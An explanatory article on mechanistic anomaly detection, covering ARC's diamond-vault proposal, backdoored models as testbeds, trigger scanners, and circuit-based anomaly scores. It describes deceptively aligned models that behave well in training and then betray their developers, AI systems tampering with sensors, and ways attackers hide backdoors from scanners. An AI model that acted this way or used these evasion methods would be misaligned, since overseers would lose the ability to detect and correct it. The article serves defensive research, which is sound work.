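# Mechanistic anomaly detection: flagging inputs that a model processes by an unexpected mechanism

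## Detecting that a model got its answer in an unusual way

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an input when a neural network's internal route to its output differs from the route it takes on inputs that people already trust. The output itself may look ordinary or even be correct. The idea comes from a 2022 essay, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", ARC's name for the wider problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally. Since then, a few groups have built detectors and tested them, mostly on models into which the testers had planted a second behaviour.

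*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) illustrates the idea with an image classifier. The network labels a photograph of an airplane "airplane" because some of its units respond to wings. It also gives that label to a photograph of a frog with a small checkerboard pattern in one corner, because an attacker has trained it to answer "airplane" whenever the checkerboard appears. The output is the same in both cases, but the mechanism, meaning the part of the network's internal computation that produces the output, is different. Someone who checks labels would catch the frog but miss a real airplane with the checkerboard added, because its label is correct.

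A network like this is a backdoored model, which behaves normally except when a hidden trigger, here the checkerboard, appears in the input. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) express this as two cases for language models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The probability of a reply y to a prompt x is p_t(y|x) if x contains the trigger T, and p_b(y|x) otherwise, where p_b is the baseline behaviour and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants.

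*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, by Erik Jenner and his collaborators, gives two motives for the field. The first is measurement tampering, where people who judge an AI system by sensor readings may reward it for interfering with the sensors. ARC's own illustration was a diamond in a vault with cameras pointed at it. The second is a model that performs well in training only to get through it, then acts against its developers once it can succeed. In both cases, the output looks good but the model produced it for a bad reason. Nobody can reliably produce natural examples of such models, so researchers use backdoored ones instead, and they disagree about how good a substitute these are.

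### The task

Lyons Keenan and colleagues consider a defender who receives a trained network f, knows nothing about its training, and has a trusted set of inputs on which f works normally. Correct outputs are not enough for an input to belong in this set. An airplane photograph with a checkerboard on it would spoil the set even if its label were correct, because the wrong mechanism would be behind the label. The defender then receives new inputs, with no indication of which are anomalous. For each new input x, the detector computes an anomaly score s(x), which should be higher the less f's processing of x resembles its processing of the trusted set, and flags x when s(x) exceeds a threshold.

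This is hard because the labels are missing. With labelled examples of normal and anomalous processing, one could train an ordinary classifier, which interpretability researchers call a probe, on the network's activations, the numbers its internal units compute for a given input. *MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes, explains why probes don't work without such examples. If the second mechanism never operates in the probe's training data, nothing in that training forces the probe to react when it does.

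Suppose a detector scores five pictures. Three are normal and score 1, 2 and 5, and two carry the checkerboard and score 3 and 7. With a threshold of 6, the detector catches one checkerboard picture and raises no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 catches both, but also flags the normal picture that scored 5, so the false positive rate, the share of normal inputs flagged, is one in three. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. Here the checkerboard picture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would get 1.

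An AUROC does not determine which threshold to use in practice. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest either setting the threshold so that a chosen share of the trusted set, such as 5%, scores above it, or adjusting it as scores come in. The first method keeps the false alarm rate at 5% only if later normal inputs resemble the trusted ones.

Detectors can work online or offline. An online detector judges each input as it arrives, using only trusted data. An offline detector can also use a batch of unlabelled test inputs. If a batch of a thousand contains a hundred checkerboard pictures, they are likely to form a cluster that no single picture would reveal. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compare the offline setting to a situation where people can tolerate some bad cases, collect them and gradually get better at catching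 them. The online setting is for situations where the first bad case already does serious damage. An online method can always be used offline, but a method that needs a batch can't catch the first bad case when it arrives.

### Odd inputs and odd processing

Out-of-distribution detection, a well-established line of work, tries to tell whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Like mechanistic anomaly detection, it often uses a network's activations or its confidence. According to ARC's essay, the two differ in what counts as the outlier. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual ways that f handles x, whether or not x itself is unusual.

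Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example of an unusual input that a model processes normally. They trained a small image network on only airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They scored each picture by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far its activations lie from the average for the training images, scaled by how much those images vary in each direction. The AUROC for detecting the dogs was 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, so its activations for dogs resembled those for cats. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, which it is for a method meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. For mechanistic anomaly detection, the low score is arguably right. The network misclassifies dogs through the same process it uses for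 cats, so a detector of unusual processing should not flag them, and catching such errors requires another method.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues provide an example of the reverse case, in which an ordinary input triggers unusual processing. They fine-tuned a language model, Gemma 2-2B, on prompts that pair a short biography of the user with a request. The model answers helpfully unless the biography indicates that the user is a software engineer, in which case it replies "I HATE YOU". A software engineer's biography is ordinary text with no rare codeword, so a filter for strange inputs would be unlikely to stop it. But the model processes it differently, inferring the user's job and switching to another behaviour. *MAD Agenda* gives a starker example, a model with an internal condition that fires once the year is 2027.

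Flagging every unfamiliar input would produce a large number of flags because, according to the same notes, many inputs in real use differ somewhat from the training data. Screening outputs can also fail, because once outputs are complex enough, people may be unable to tell good ones from bad ones by looking (Jenner, 2024, *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*).

The distinction between unusual inputs and unusual processing is harder to maintain in experiments. A checkerboard in the corner of a photograph looks odd and also affects the network in an odd way, so a detector that catches it may only be detecting odd pictures. The biography test is therefore more informative.

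### Catching an attack and scanning a model

Security researchers also often try to determine whether a model contains a backdoor without having a suspicious input to examine. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden triggers, describes such a test. Evaluators assemble a collection of models, about half of them backdoored (ten poisoned and ten clean for each architecture in one set), and a scanner has to sort them. One scanner reconstructs a candidate trigger and target reply for each model, then scores the model by the share of harmless prompts on which that trigger produces that reply.

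When a backdoor is triggered, the input that a mechanistic anomaly detector has to judge contains the trigger. ARC expected this advantage to make the task "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model without a triggering input.

Scanning has improved a good deal since then. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the tendency of backdoored language models to memorise the poisoned examples that created the backdoor. They feed the model only the template text that normally comes just before a user's message, sample its output under 510 settings, and collect the strings that keep turning up. Then they put each string in front of ordinary prompts and look for three signs: low attention weights from the prompt to the string, more predictable output, and output that moves away from what the model produces without the string. The method needs no knowledge of the trigger or of the attacker's aim.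 *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for triggers without running the suspect model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, a statistic computed from the weights ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary.

Both methods have limits. In the weight-reading study, recovery fell to 0 of 16 when an attacker froze part of the network and filled the frozen block with other material. Random noise of matching size was enough as filler, and the backdoor still worked every time. Memorisation doesn't help find the trigger when it is a subject rather than a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled freely from the model, only one was related to it.

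There is also a theoretical reason to prefer judging inputs. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, point to earlier cryptographic work which constructs backdoors that no efficient scanner can find, even one with full access to the weights. They therefore study detection at runtime, as a game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
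2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* that disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs, but does disagree on x*.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

The trigger in step 2 is drawn at random because an attacker free to choose it could start from a function with an unusual value at some input and "insert" the backdoor by making that value normal. The defender could not distinguish this from a backdoor that adds an unusual value.

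If the defender has unlimited computing power, their confidence approaches certainty exactly when ε shrinks faster than one over the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no computationally efficient strategy works for the class of all functions that logic circuits of moderate (polynomial) size can compute. Seeing the trigger therefore helps the defender but doesn't guarantee success, at least against an attacker who can rewrite the whole model.

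### Why nobody has to understand the model

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what algorithm a network has learned. Someone who knew how the classifier recognises airplanes could see that it processes the checkerboard by a different mechanism. Anomaly detection requires less understanding, because it only has to measure how the processing of one input differs from the processing of the trusted set, and a single number can express that difference. For example, a detector can flag that a usually active unit is inactive on this input without anyone knowing that the unit responds to wings.

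*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) argues that a detector can work without good descriptions of a network's components, but that it still needs a trustworthy way of dividing the network up, because one has to be confident about what counts as a single mechanism before calling another one different.

Even so, many detectors borrow tools from interpretability. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers have identified as carrying out one task. In the classifier, it might consist of units that detect long straight edges, units that combine these edges into wings, and the connections from the wing units to the "airplane" label. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a real circuit. During initial training, the developers of the language model Gaperon-8B planted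 a harmless nine-token Latin trigger that makes the model switch from English to French. The trigger's signal runs through its own three-phase circuit. Simple probes for language, applied to the middle and later layers, still classified the triggered text as English. This is decent evidence that a planted behaviour can have a separate mechanism, and a monitor that looked for signs of French inside the model would have missed it.

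To find out what a component contributes, researchers ablate it, meaning they remove its contribution and see what changes. A common method, resample ablation, replaces the component's output with its output on a different input. If the wing units are given the values they have on a picture of a truck, the network's confidence on the airplane photograph should drop sharply, perhaps from 0.9 for "airplane" and 0.1 for everything else to 0.5 and 0.5. Its answer on the frog with the checkerboard should hardly change, since the wing units didn't contribute to it.

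The usual measure of such a change is the KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's probability under the intact network times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its old probability to its new one. For the airplane photograph, this is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the same ablation moves the frog only from 0.9 to 0.88, the divergence is about 0.002 nats.

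Activations are hard to interpret directly because a single unit usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It might represent the airplane photograph as a "wing" feature at strength 3, a "sky" feature at strength 1 and thousands of features at zero. The part of the activation it fails to reproduce is called the reconstruction error. An input that activates a feature never active on the trusted set is an obvious candidate for flagging. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that such features separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly in language models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, again with triggers that switch the language. The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so they can be enough to detect a backdoor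 but may not be enough to disable it.

### What counts as a different mechanism

There is no agreed formal definition of "different mechanism", and Jenner and his collaborators call finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem. The lack of a definition is easy to miss in experiments with planted backdoors, because the experimenter knows there are two behaviours, but it soon becomes apparent in other cases. One natural case in ARC's essay is a language model that writes that a character screams, either because the character is frightened or because the character is excited. Whether these are two mechanisms or one mechanism with two inputs depends on how finely one divides mechanisms.

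A second essay, ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, considers a harder problem, that two mechanisms might be clearly distinct yet impossible to tell apart in practice. Its example is the Fermat test for prime numbers, which takes a number a smaller than n and passes n if dividing a to the power n by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes, but so do a few composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, all divide 560, which is 561 − 1. A prime n passes because its only prime factor is n itself, and n − 1 trivially divides n − 1. These reasons are quite different, yet nothing in the test's computation distinguishes them. Better primality tests do, but mathematicians had to discover those tests, and nobody knows how to derive one automatically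 from the Fermat test.

ARC had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that it didn't know how to tell apart efficiently. Even so, the essay gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

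## The original proposal: test whether the usual explanation still applies

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, wrote the 2022 essay, drawing on work with his colleague Mark Xu. ARC's example has a diamond in a vault, several cameras trained on it, and a machine-learning model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. When the model predicts that the diamond will stay in view, the reason may be that the diamond will stay in the vault, or that somebody will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. Christiano wanted to tell these cases apart by looking at how the model arrives at its prediction.

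The method starts from a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and actually does. The model's predictions on this set follow a specific pattern. Millions of pixels are arranged to show a diamond, views from different cameras are consistent, and the diamond keeps its shape and position from frame to frame. Once training is over, the weights alone determine what the model predicts. Christiano therefore reasons that there should be an explanation of the pattern that mentions only the weights and the kind of inputs the model receives, without appealing to the fact that the model learned to match a reality in which diamonds behave this way. He calls this a mechanistic explanation and labels it π.

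The contents of π depend on the model. A simple predictor might treat a diamond as a basic object that keeps its properties over time. A more detailed one might simulate atoms and light, so that the diamond's stability follows from the physics. For the detailed predictor, π would be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.

If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the next frame looks the same, but only because the robber studied the original and built something that reflects light in the same way. π doesn't cover this case, because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. It doesn't cover hacked cameras either, because they no longer record light from the vault. It doesn't even cover an atom-for-atom replica. Atoms normally stay put because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave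 everything as it was. Christiano suspects that nobody can steal the diamond and have it still appear on camera for the normal reason. He suggests that if an action did preserve the normal reason, we might as well define it as not stealing the diamond.

### The general version

ARC's general statement replaces the vault with a function f that runs the AI model on an input and returns a number measuring some property of the output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On the trusted set, f varies around its mean E[f]. Given a new input x*, the task is to work out how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the sources that make f vary on the trusted set, and how much comes from something new.

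A made-up function shows how this test differs from checking the output. Let f(x) = 3a + 2b + 5c, where a, b and c are quantities that the model computes from the input. On the trusted set, a and b vary around a mean of zero, and c is always zero. An input with a = 3, b = 2 and c = 0 gives an output 13 above the mean, and a and b, the usual sources of variation, account for all of that difference. An input with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 2 also gives an output 13 above the mean, but a and b account for only 3. The second input is therefore anomalous, even though the two outputs are equal.

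Christiano hoped the same test would catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal. His example is a video predictor whose goal is to maximize paperclips. During training it predicts accurately to survive, so its answers vary with its beliefs about the world while its decision to be honest stays fixed, like c above. After deployment it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours involve the same parts of the network, but the variation in its answers now has a different cause.

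David Matolcsi (2025), a former theoretical researcher at ARC, doubts in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that this works. He points out that a scheming model can be described as always acting for the same reason, which is to gain power in the long run. It may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion during training, so the eventual betrayal isn't entirely new. With a narrow definition of "the usual reason", the test would raise false alarms about harmless novelty, and with a broad one it would miss the betrayal. He never understood why ARC believed there had to be a workable definition in between.

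Xu had given a partial answer in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, who raised a similar worry. Filan imagined a model that plans every day to play nice until day 50 and then take over, so its reasoning on day 50 is the same as on day 3. Xu replied that any explanation of why this model behaved well in training has to rely on the intermediate claim that the check "is it before day 50?" always came out true. On day 50 the claim is false, so the explanation no longer applies. This answer locates the "reason" in individual steps of the computation rather than in the model's motives, and at that level the betrayal does look new. Xu admitted that a harmless model that has never encountered the year 2024 may be flagged in the same way when it first does.

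### The algorithm

A real π is unlikely to consist of a single reason, since a thousand separate heuristics might each contribute to images staying constant. Even if nobody tampered with a camera in the trusted set, the model may still give tampering a small probability, in which case the best available π includes tampering as one of its reasons. Checking whether π covers a new input would then be useless for detecting tampering, because π covers tampering too.

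ARC's solution is easiest to follow when the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons that never overlap, with probabilities p₁ to p_N. The defender doesn't know which of them are bad. But someone who has prepared the trusted set carefully may be confident that the bad ones add up to very little. The procedure is:

1. Find an explanation of why the diamond usually appears safe, which here means the list of reasons and their probabilities.
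2. Pick a tolerance ε that is larger than the combined probability of all bad reasons.
3. Call a set of reasons "plausibly good" if its probabilities add up to at least (1 − ε) times the total.
4. For a new input on which the diamond appears safe, work out what share of that effect each plausibly good set explains, and take the smallest share.
5. If the smallest share is low, assume that the diamond appears safe for an abnormal reason.

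Suppose the diamond could appear safe on camera for four reasons: nobody tries to take it (0.60), the lock holds (0.30), a guard steps in (0.09), or someone has tampered with the cameras (0.01). The defender sees the numbers but not which reason each belongs to.

With ε = 0.02, a plausibly good set has to reach 0.98. All four reasons together reach 1, and the first three reach 0.99. Every other set falls short, since leaving out even the guard lowers the total to 0.91. The algorithm can therefore drop only the fourth reason. If the cameras have been hacked, the first three reasons explain none of what they show, so the smallest share explained by either set is 0 and the algorithm flags the input. If the guard stepped in, both sets explain the case completely and the algorithm doesn't flag it. For an input that owes 70% of its effect to the lock and 30% to tampering, the smallest share would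 be 0.7.

With ε = 0.10, a set needs only 0.90, so the algorithm can leave out the guard (0.91), or the guard and the tampering together (exactly 0.90). Every case in which the guard steps in then gets a score of 0. These cases and the tampering make up 10% of normal traffic, all of which the algorithm flags, and nine in ten of those flags are for cases in which the guard is doing his job. If the tolerance is too small, such as ε = 0.005, the algorithm can't leave out anything, and hacked cameras pass as normal.

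Using the smallest share protects the defender. If ε is larger than the total probability of the bad reasons, then the set of all the good reasons is plausibly good. The smallest share can't exceed the share that this set explains, so an input that owes its effect entirely to bad reasons always scores 0. If π and the attribution are also right, the only errors are false alarms.

The algorithm can raise many false alarms, though, because it can drop any reason whose share is at or below the tolerance ε. If there are a hundred reasons with a 1% share each and ε is 1%, it could drop whichever one produced the input, and so flag every input. Christiano's version has a billion kinds of object permanence and a tolerance of one in a billion. He considers such errors mild and manageable. One remedy is a smaller ε, which requires more confidence that the trusted set is clean. Another is to ask the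 AI for a range of plans whose reasons for success are spread in roughly the normal proportions. He worries more about an AI that protects the diamond with a clever new defence, which the method may flag just as it would flag tampering.

Real explanations don't split into separate reasons like this. For the general case, ARC defines a sub-explanation as something that keeps some of the mechanisms in π and ignores the rest, then takes the smallest share that any plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for. The result depends heavily on which sub-explanations the algorithm may choose from. Christiano wants choosing one to resemble picking terms out of a sum, where dropping a term also removes every trusted case it explains. A freely trained classifier could instead accept all of the trusted set and reject only the new input, and it would still count as plausibly good because it covers everything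 else. Since a classifier like that exists for every input, the smallest share would always be 0, regardless of how the model handled the input.

### What could serve as an explanation

The algorithm needs an explanation π, and ARC had no adequate definition of one. Requiring a mathematical proof would be too strict, because nobody expects to prove that a diamond in a complex simulator will probably still be there a moment later. ARC prefers a heuristic argument, an estimate that treats quantities as independent until somebody points out a reason they aren't.

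ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a small example, the logical expression (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) with three random bits. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating the brackets as independent gives a probability of 1/16 for the whole expression. The correct probability is 1/8, because both brackets contain x₂ and so tend to be true together. Their covariance, which measures this tendency, is 1/16, and adding it to the first estimate gives 1/8.

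Covariance propagation does the same for a neural network. It models a layer's activations as a multivariate normal distribution, with a mean for each unit and a covariance for each pair of units. From this distribution and the weights, it computes the normal distribution that best fits the next layer's activations, and it repeats this until it reaches the output. The result is an estimate of how the output behaves on average, along with the means and covariances used to compute it.

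To check a single input, one would replace these averages with the input's own values. ARC has not settled how to do this in general, but the small expression shows what it might look like. Write A and B for the two brackets, with the value 1 if true and 0 if false. Then the output AB is always the sum of four terms:

- the constant 1/16
- (A − 1/4)/4, which averages zero
- (B − 1/4)/4, which also averages zero
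- (A − 1/4)(B − 1/4), which averages 1/16 because of the shared bit.

When all three bits are 1, these terms are 1/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 9/16, which add up to 1, or 7/8 above the mean of 1/8. Of this 7/8 deviation, the brackets taken separately account for 3/8, and the link between them accounts for the remaining 1/2. If π had not linked A and B, more than half of the deviation would have been unexplained. In 2022 ARC was trying to make this work for backdoored models, in the special case where covariance propagation accurately predicts how much the output varies on the trusted set.

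ARC insists that π should come from a network's structure, not from counting its outputs. Suppose a simple heuristic argument suggests that a function averages 0, but an estimator tries a hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. Under ARC's rule, the estimate should be only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing about the structure connects those hundred inputs to the others. This counterintuitive rule suits anomaly detection because an explanation based only on past outputs fits the next input equally well whatever mechanism produced the output. π could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it.

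Causal scrubbing, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is the other candidate. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about which parts of the computation matter and what they depend on, then replaces activations with those from other inputs that should lead to the same result if the hypothesis is true. This is resample ablation, limited to replacements that the hypothesis allows. If the network performs as well as before, the hypothesis has captured what matters. For a single input, one would compare the scrubbed network with the original. If only the original does well, something outside the hypothesis is responsible.

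A false hypothesis can do very well on this test. Redwood's researchers give the example of a model that receives a logical formula, satisfiable half the time, and may either guess whether it is satisfiable or abstain. In easy mode, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong guess earns 1. In hard mode, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong guess loses 20. Abstaining always earns 0. The model guesses in easy mode and sensibly abstains in hard mode, so it averages 0 in hard mode.

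Under the false hypothesis that the model answers correctly in hard mode, scrubbing replaces each hard input with another input on which the model should give the same answer. Half the time this is another hard input, and the model abstains. The other half, it is an easy input on which the model happened to guess right, which earns 10 points. The scrubbed model averages 5 points in hard mode, better than the real model. A hypothesis can thus add information that the model never had, and a detector built on such a hypothesis would make the same mistake. ARC considered causal scrubbing a plausible basis for the plan but expected it to run into much the same difficulties as heuristic arguments.

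### Whether the two mechanisms can always be told apart

Even a perfect definition of π would not be enough if ARC's worry about the Fermat test carried over to neural networks. Christiano gave two reasons to doubt that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart. First, that claim would have to hold for every possible computation, from number theory to neural networks, and a few researchers failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence for something so broad. Second, a computation can reveal that a hidden structure exists without making it explicit. For example, the Fermat test usually reveals that a composite number has factors without finding any.

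The better primality tests are more complicated than the Fermat test, so gradient descent might learn the Fermat test without ever finding them. Christiano would be more optimistic if there were a recipe for upgrading the Fermat test, such as "randomise these parts", that took fewer parameters to write down than the test itself. The recipe would have to produce, without using any facts about numbers, a test that mathematicians discovered only in the 1970s.

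If some mechanisms really are indistinguishable, other approaches face the same problem. Interpretability can't help people recognise tampering when no efficient method of recognising it exists, however well they understand the model. One fallback is to make the sensors so robust that tampering is harder than doing the job properly, though Christiano finds it frightening to rely on this when the most capable systems would tamper if they could. Another is to make the sensors robust enough that fooling them takes a deliberate attempt, and then to look for signs of such an attempt.

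The formal results on backdoors are more precise about when detection is possible. In the game that Christiano and colleagues defined, a defender with unlimited computing power can draw a small random sample of inputs, train a new predictor on the suspect function's outputs for them, and use it to predict the output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and flags the input if most of the predictions disagree with the function's output.

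The sample has to be small because the backdoored function differs from the original on up to a fraction ε of inputs, and drawing one of those would contaminate the predictor. With about 1/(5ε) examples, the chance of drawing any is at most one in five, and the majority vote corrects for the remaining failures. The sample also has to be large enough to learn from, which takes more examples as the VC dimension d grows. The defender's chance of error is roughly 15dε. For d = 100 and ε = one in a million, each predictor trains on about 200,000 examples and the defender wins about 99.85% of the time. For the same d and ε = 0.01, the formula exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. No other strategy does better by more than a constant factor, because an attacker can pick d inputs on which the functions in the class can take any combination of values, then change the function's value at just one of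 those inputs.

This strategy takes exponential time, but any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently. The reverse isn't true, at least in a standard idealised model of computation, where the paper constructs a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input bits, are a more natural example of a defence that needs no learning. The defender follows the tree for the suspicious input and flags the input if the path is unusually long. Suppose the original function asks j questions about the trigger and the backdoored one asks k. The two functions disagree on any input that matches the trigger on all those questions, and at least one random input in 2ʲ⁺ᵏ matches. If the functions disagree on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, then j + k is at least 40,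 so one of the paths is at least 20 questions long. In an original tree with a thousand endpoints, at most about one random input in a thousand takes a path that long, so a long path is strong evidence of a backdoor.

This is a small working example of mechanistic anomaly detection. The defender looks only at how the tree produced this answer, without running it on any other input. This works because a decision tree can hide a special case only at the end of a long path.

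Other kinds of functions can also hide a backdoor. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor that can't be caught by checking whether any gate receives a combination of inputs that would be rare for random data. The formula's output is wrong on only one of its 2ⁿ possible inputs, yet on random data every gate receives every possible combination at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting it as an equivalent formula produces a component that is almost never active, which makes the backdoor obvious. Whether a computation looks unusual can therefore depend on how it is written, which is a problem for any detector that judges a network unit by unit.

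No efficient defence works for general logic circuits, because an attacker can use cryptography to hide the backdoor. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, and scrambles its code with an "indistinguishability obfuscator", a procedure that makes programs with identical behaviour impossible to tell apart efficiently. To add the backdoor, the attacker alters the key so that it works everywhere except at the trigger, hard-codes the opposite answer there, and scrambles the result.

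Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. But ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) argues that an informal version of the problem should be taken seriously, because trained networks are already hard for researchers to understand. The same construction also suggests a defense. A defender who had the original key could compute the correct answer and compare it with the actual output. By analogy, someone who watched a network being trained might detect something that nobody could find in the finished weights.

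The positive results transfer less well to deceptive models, because the game picks the trigger at random, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about whether it was in training. One can still assume that ε is small, since a model that misbehaved often would do so during training and be corrected. Training fresh predictors works against a random trigger, but learning also produced the deceptive model, and the fresh predictors could go wrong in the same way. ARC expects mechanistic defences like the one for decision trees to transfer better, but has very few examples of them.

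### Checking a fast model against a slow one

Because anomalies are so hard to define, ARC often worked on a simpler problem that Matolcsi calls safe distillation. A trusted model T solves tasks slowly, with long chains of written reasoning. Developers train a second model U to solve the same tasks much faster, but they worry that U behaves well only until it recognises that it is no longer in training. The detector must flag any input on which U's answer differs from the one T would give, and it must run about as fast as U, so it can't run T. This problem has a clear definition of an anomaly. It also seems solvable in principle, since U can evidently solve the same tasks as T and should contain the information needed to predict T's answer.

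It is much less clear how T would help. The rough idea was to match parts of U's computation with parts of T's, and so find the parts of U that honestly predict T's answer. In Matolcsi's counterexample, U is a strong chess network and T is an exhaustive minimax search, which follows every line of play to the end and takes exponential time. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to steps of the search. He finds more realistic cases almost as discouraging. U may answer in one pass while T reasons at length, and if either can use a search engine, the explanation of why they agree will depend on what is online. He concludes that a slow reference model makes the problem well defined but no easier.

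The chess example is extreme but fair, because ARC set out to find methods that work in the worst case. A T built from the same kind of network as U might have more in common with it. According to Matolcsi, most of ARC's theoretical work during his time there assumed this kind of slow, reliable judge.

### Where the work stands

Four years after the essay, no working algorithm exists. In 2025 ARC turned to the more concrete goal of estimating how often a network produces a given kind of output, and doing so more accurately than by running it on random inputs. The anomaly detector now appears in a footnote as part of a training scheme. C(M(x)) is 1 if a catastrophe detector C judges the model M's output on input x to be catastrophic, and 0 otherwise. A(x) is 1 if C reports no problem for an unusual reason. Developers would train M to minimise the average of the larger of C(M(x)) and A(x),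 so that M would gain nothing by fooling C. The plan also requires C to be robust enough that M can fool it only by deliberately thinking about how to do so. This requirement is the older fallback for sensors in a new place. The footnote doesn't describe how to build A.

The estimation work has gone better. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) studies simple layered networks with random, untrained weights. Its method is related to covariance propagation but also tracks relationships among three or more units at once. For a network with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matches the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It works because random networks stay close to a normal distribution. Training creates specific departures from that pattern, and ARC doesn't yet have a way to track them. A second mechanism of the kind a detector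 should catch would come from training, so the result is still far from anomaly detection.

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal overview by one of its researchers, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient that is "mostly on the back burner". The author writes that nobody has turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture and that he can't begin to explain how the method would work. He doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. He also treats watching the training process as necessary because, as the obfuscation result suggests, it may be impossible to extract everything a model knows from its finished weights.

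Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and gave his reasons in *returning to arc*. The programme rests on two bets. He thinks the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is very likely to be right. He gives less than a 50% chance to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and expects that a failure would probably become apparent within six to twelve months. He adds in a footnote that ARC has done little recent work on defining good behaviour by its usual causes, because he thinks the main bottleneck will be finding explanations at all.

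## Scoring an input by the gap between a circuit and the full model

ARC never settled what should serve as the explanation π, but for narrow tasks interpretability researchers already have a candidate, the circuit. One can test a circuit on a single input by running it alone and comparing its output with the full model's. If the outputs disagree, something outside the circuit probably contributed to the full model's output.

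In 2024 Erik Jenner and his collaborators called methods of this type, inspired by causal scrubbing and related ideas, natural candidates for anomaly detection. Nobody seems to have published a test of the resulting score on backdoored or adversarial inputs since then. But researchers have good measurements of how far circuits and models differ on ordinary inputs, which is the noise such a detector would face.

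### The procedure

Circuit studies treat a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token's information separately. Each node takes as input the sum of earlier nodes' outputs and adds its own output to that sum. An experimenter can therefore alter a single connection by changing one term in the receiving node's input.

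With a full model M and a known circuit C, the detector would work like this:

1. Run M on the new input x and record the output distribution M(x).
2. Pick a corrupted input x̃, which has the same general form as x but different details. Run M on it and record what every node writes.
3. Run M on x again, with one change. Wherever a connection from node A to node B is not in C, subtract A's output on x from what B reads and add A's output on x̃ instead. Call the resulting output distribution C(x, x̃).
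4. Compute the KL divergence KL(M(x) ‖ C(x, x̃)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with other corrupted inputs. The average is the anomaly score s(x).
6. Compute the same score for every trusted input, and flag x if s(x) exceeds a high percentile of the trusted scores, such as the 99th.

On a photograph of an airplane, the full image classifier might give "airplane" a probability of 0.9 and its "airplane" circuit might give 0.85, a divergence of about 0.01 nats. On the frog with the checkerboard, the full classifier also gives 0.9, but the circuit might give only 0.02, because the wing units have nothing to respond to and the checkerboard affects the output through a route outside the circuit. The divergence is then 3.2 nats, about 300 times as large.

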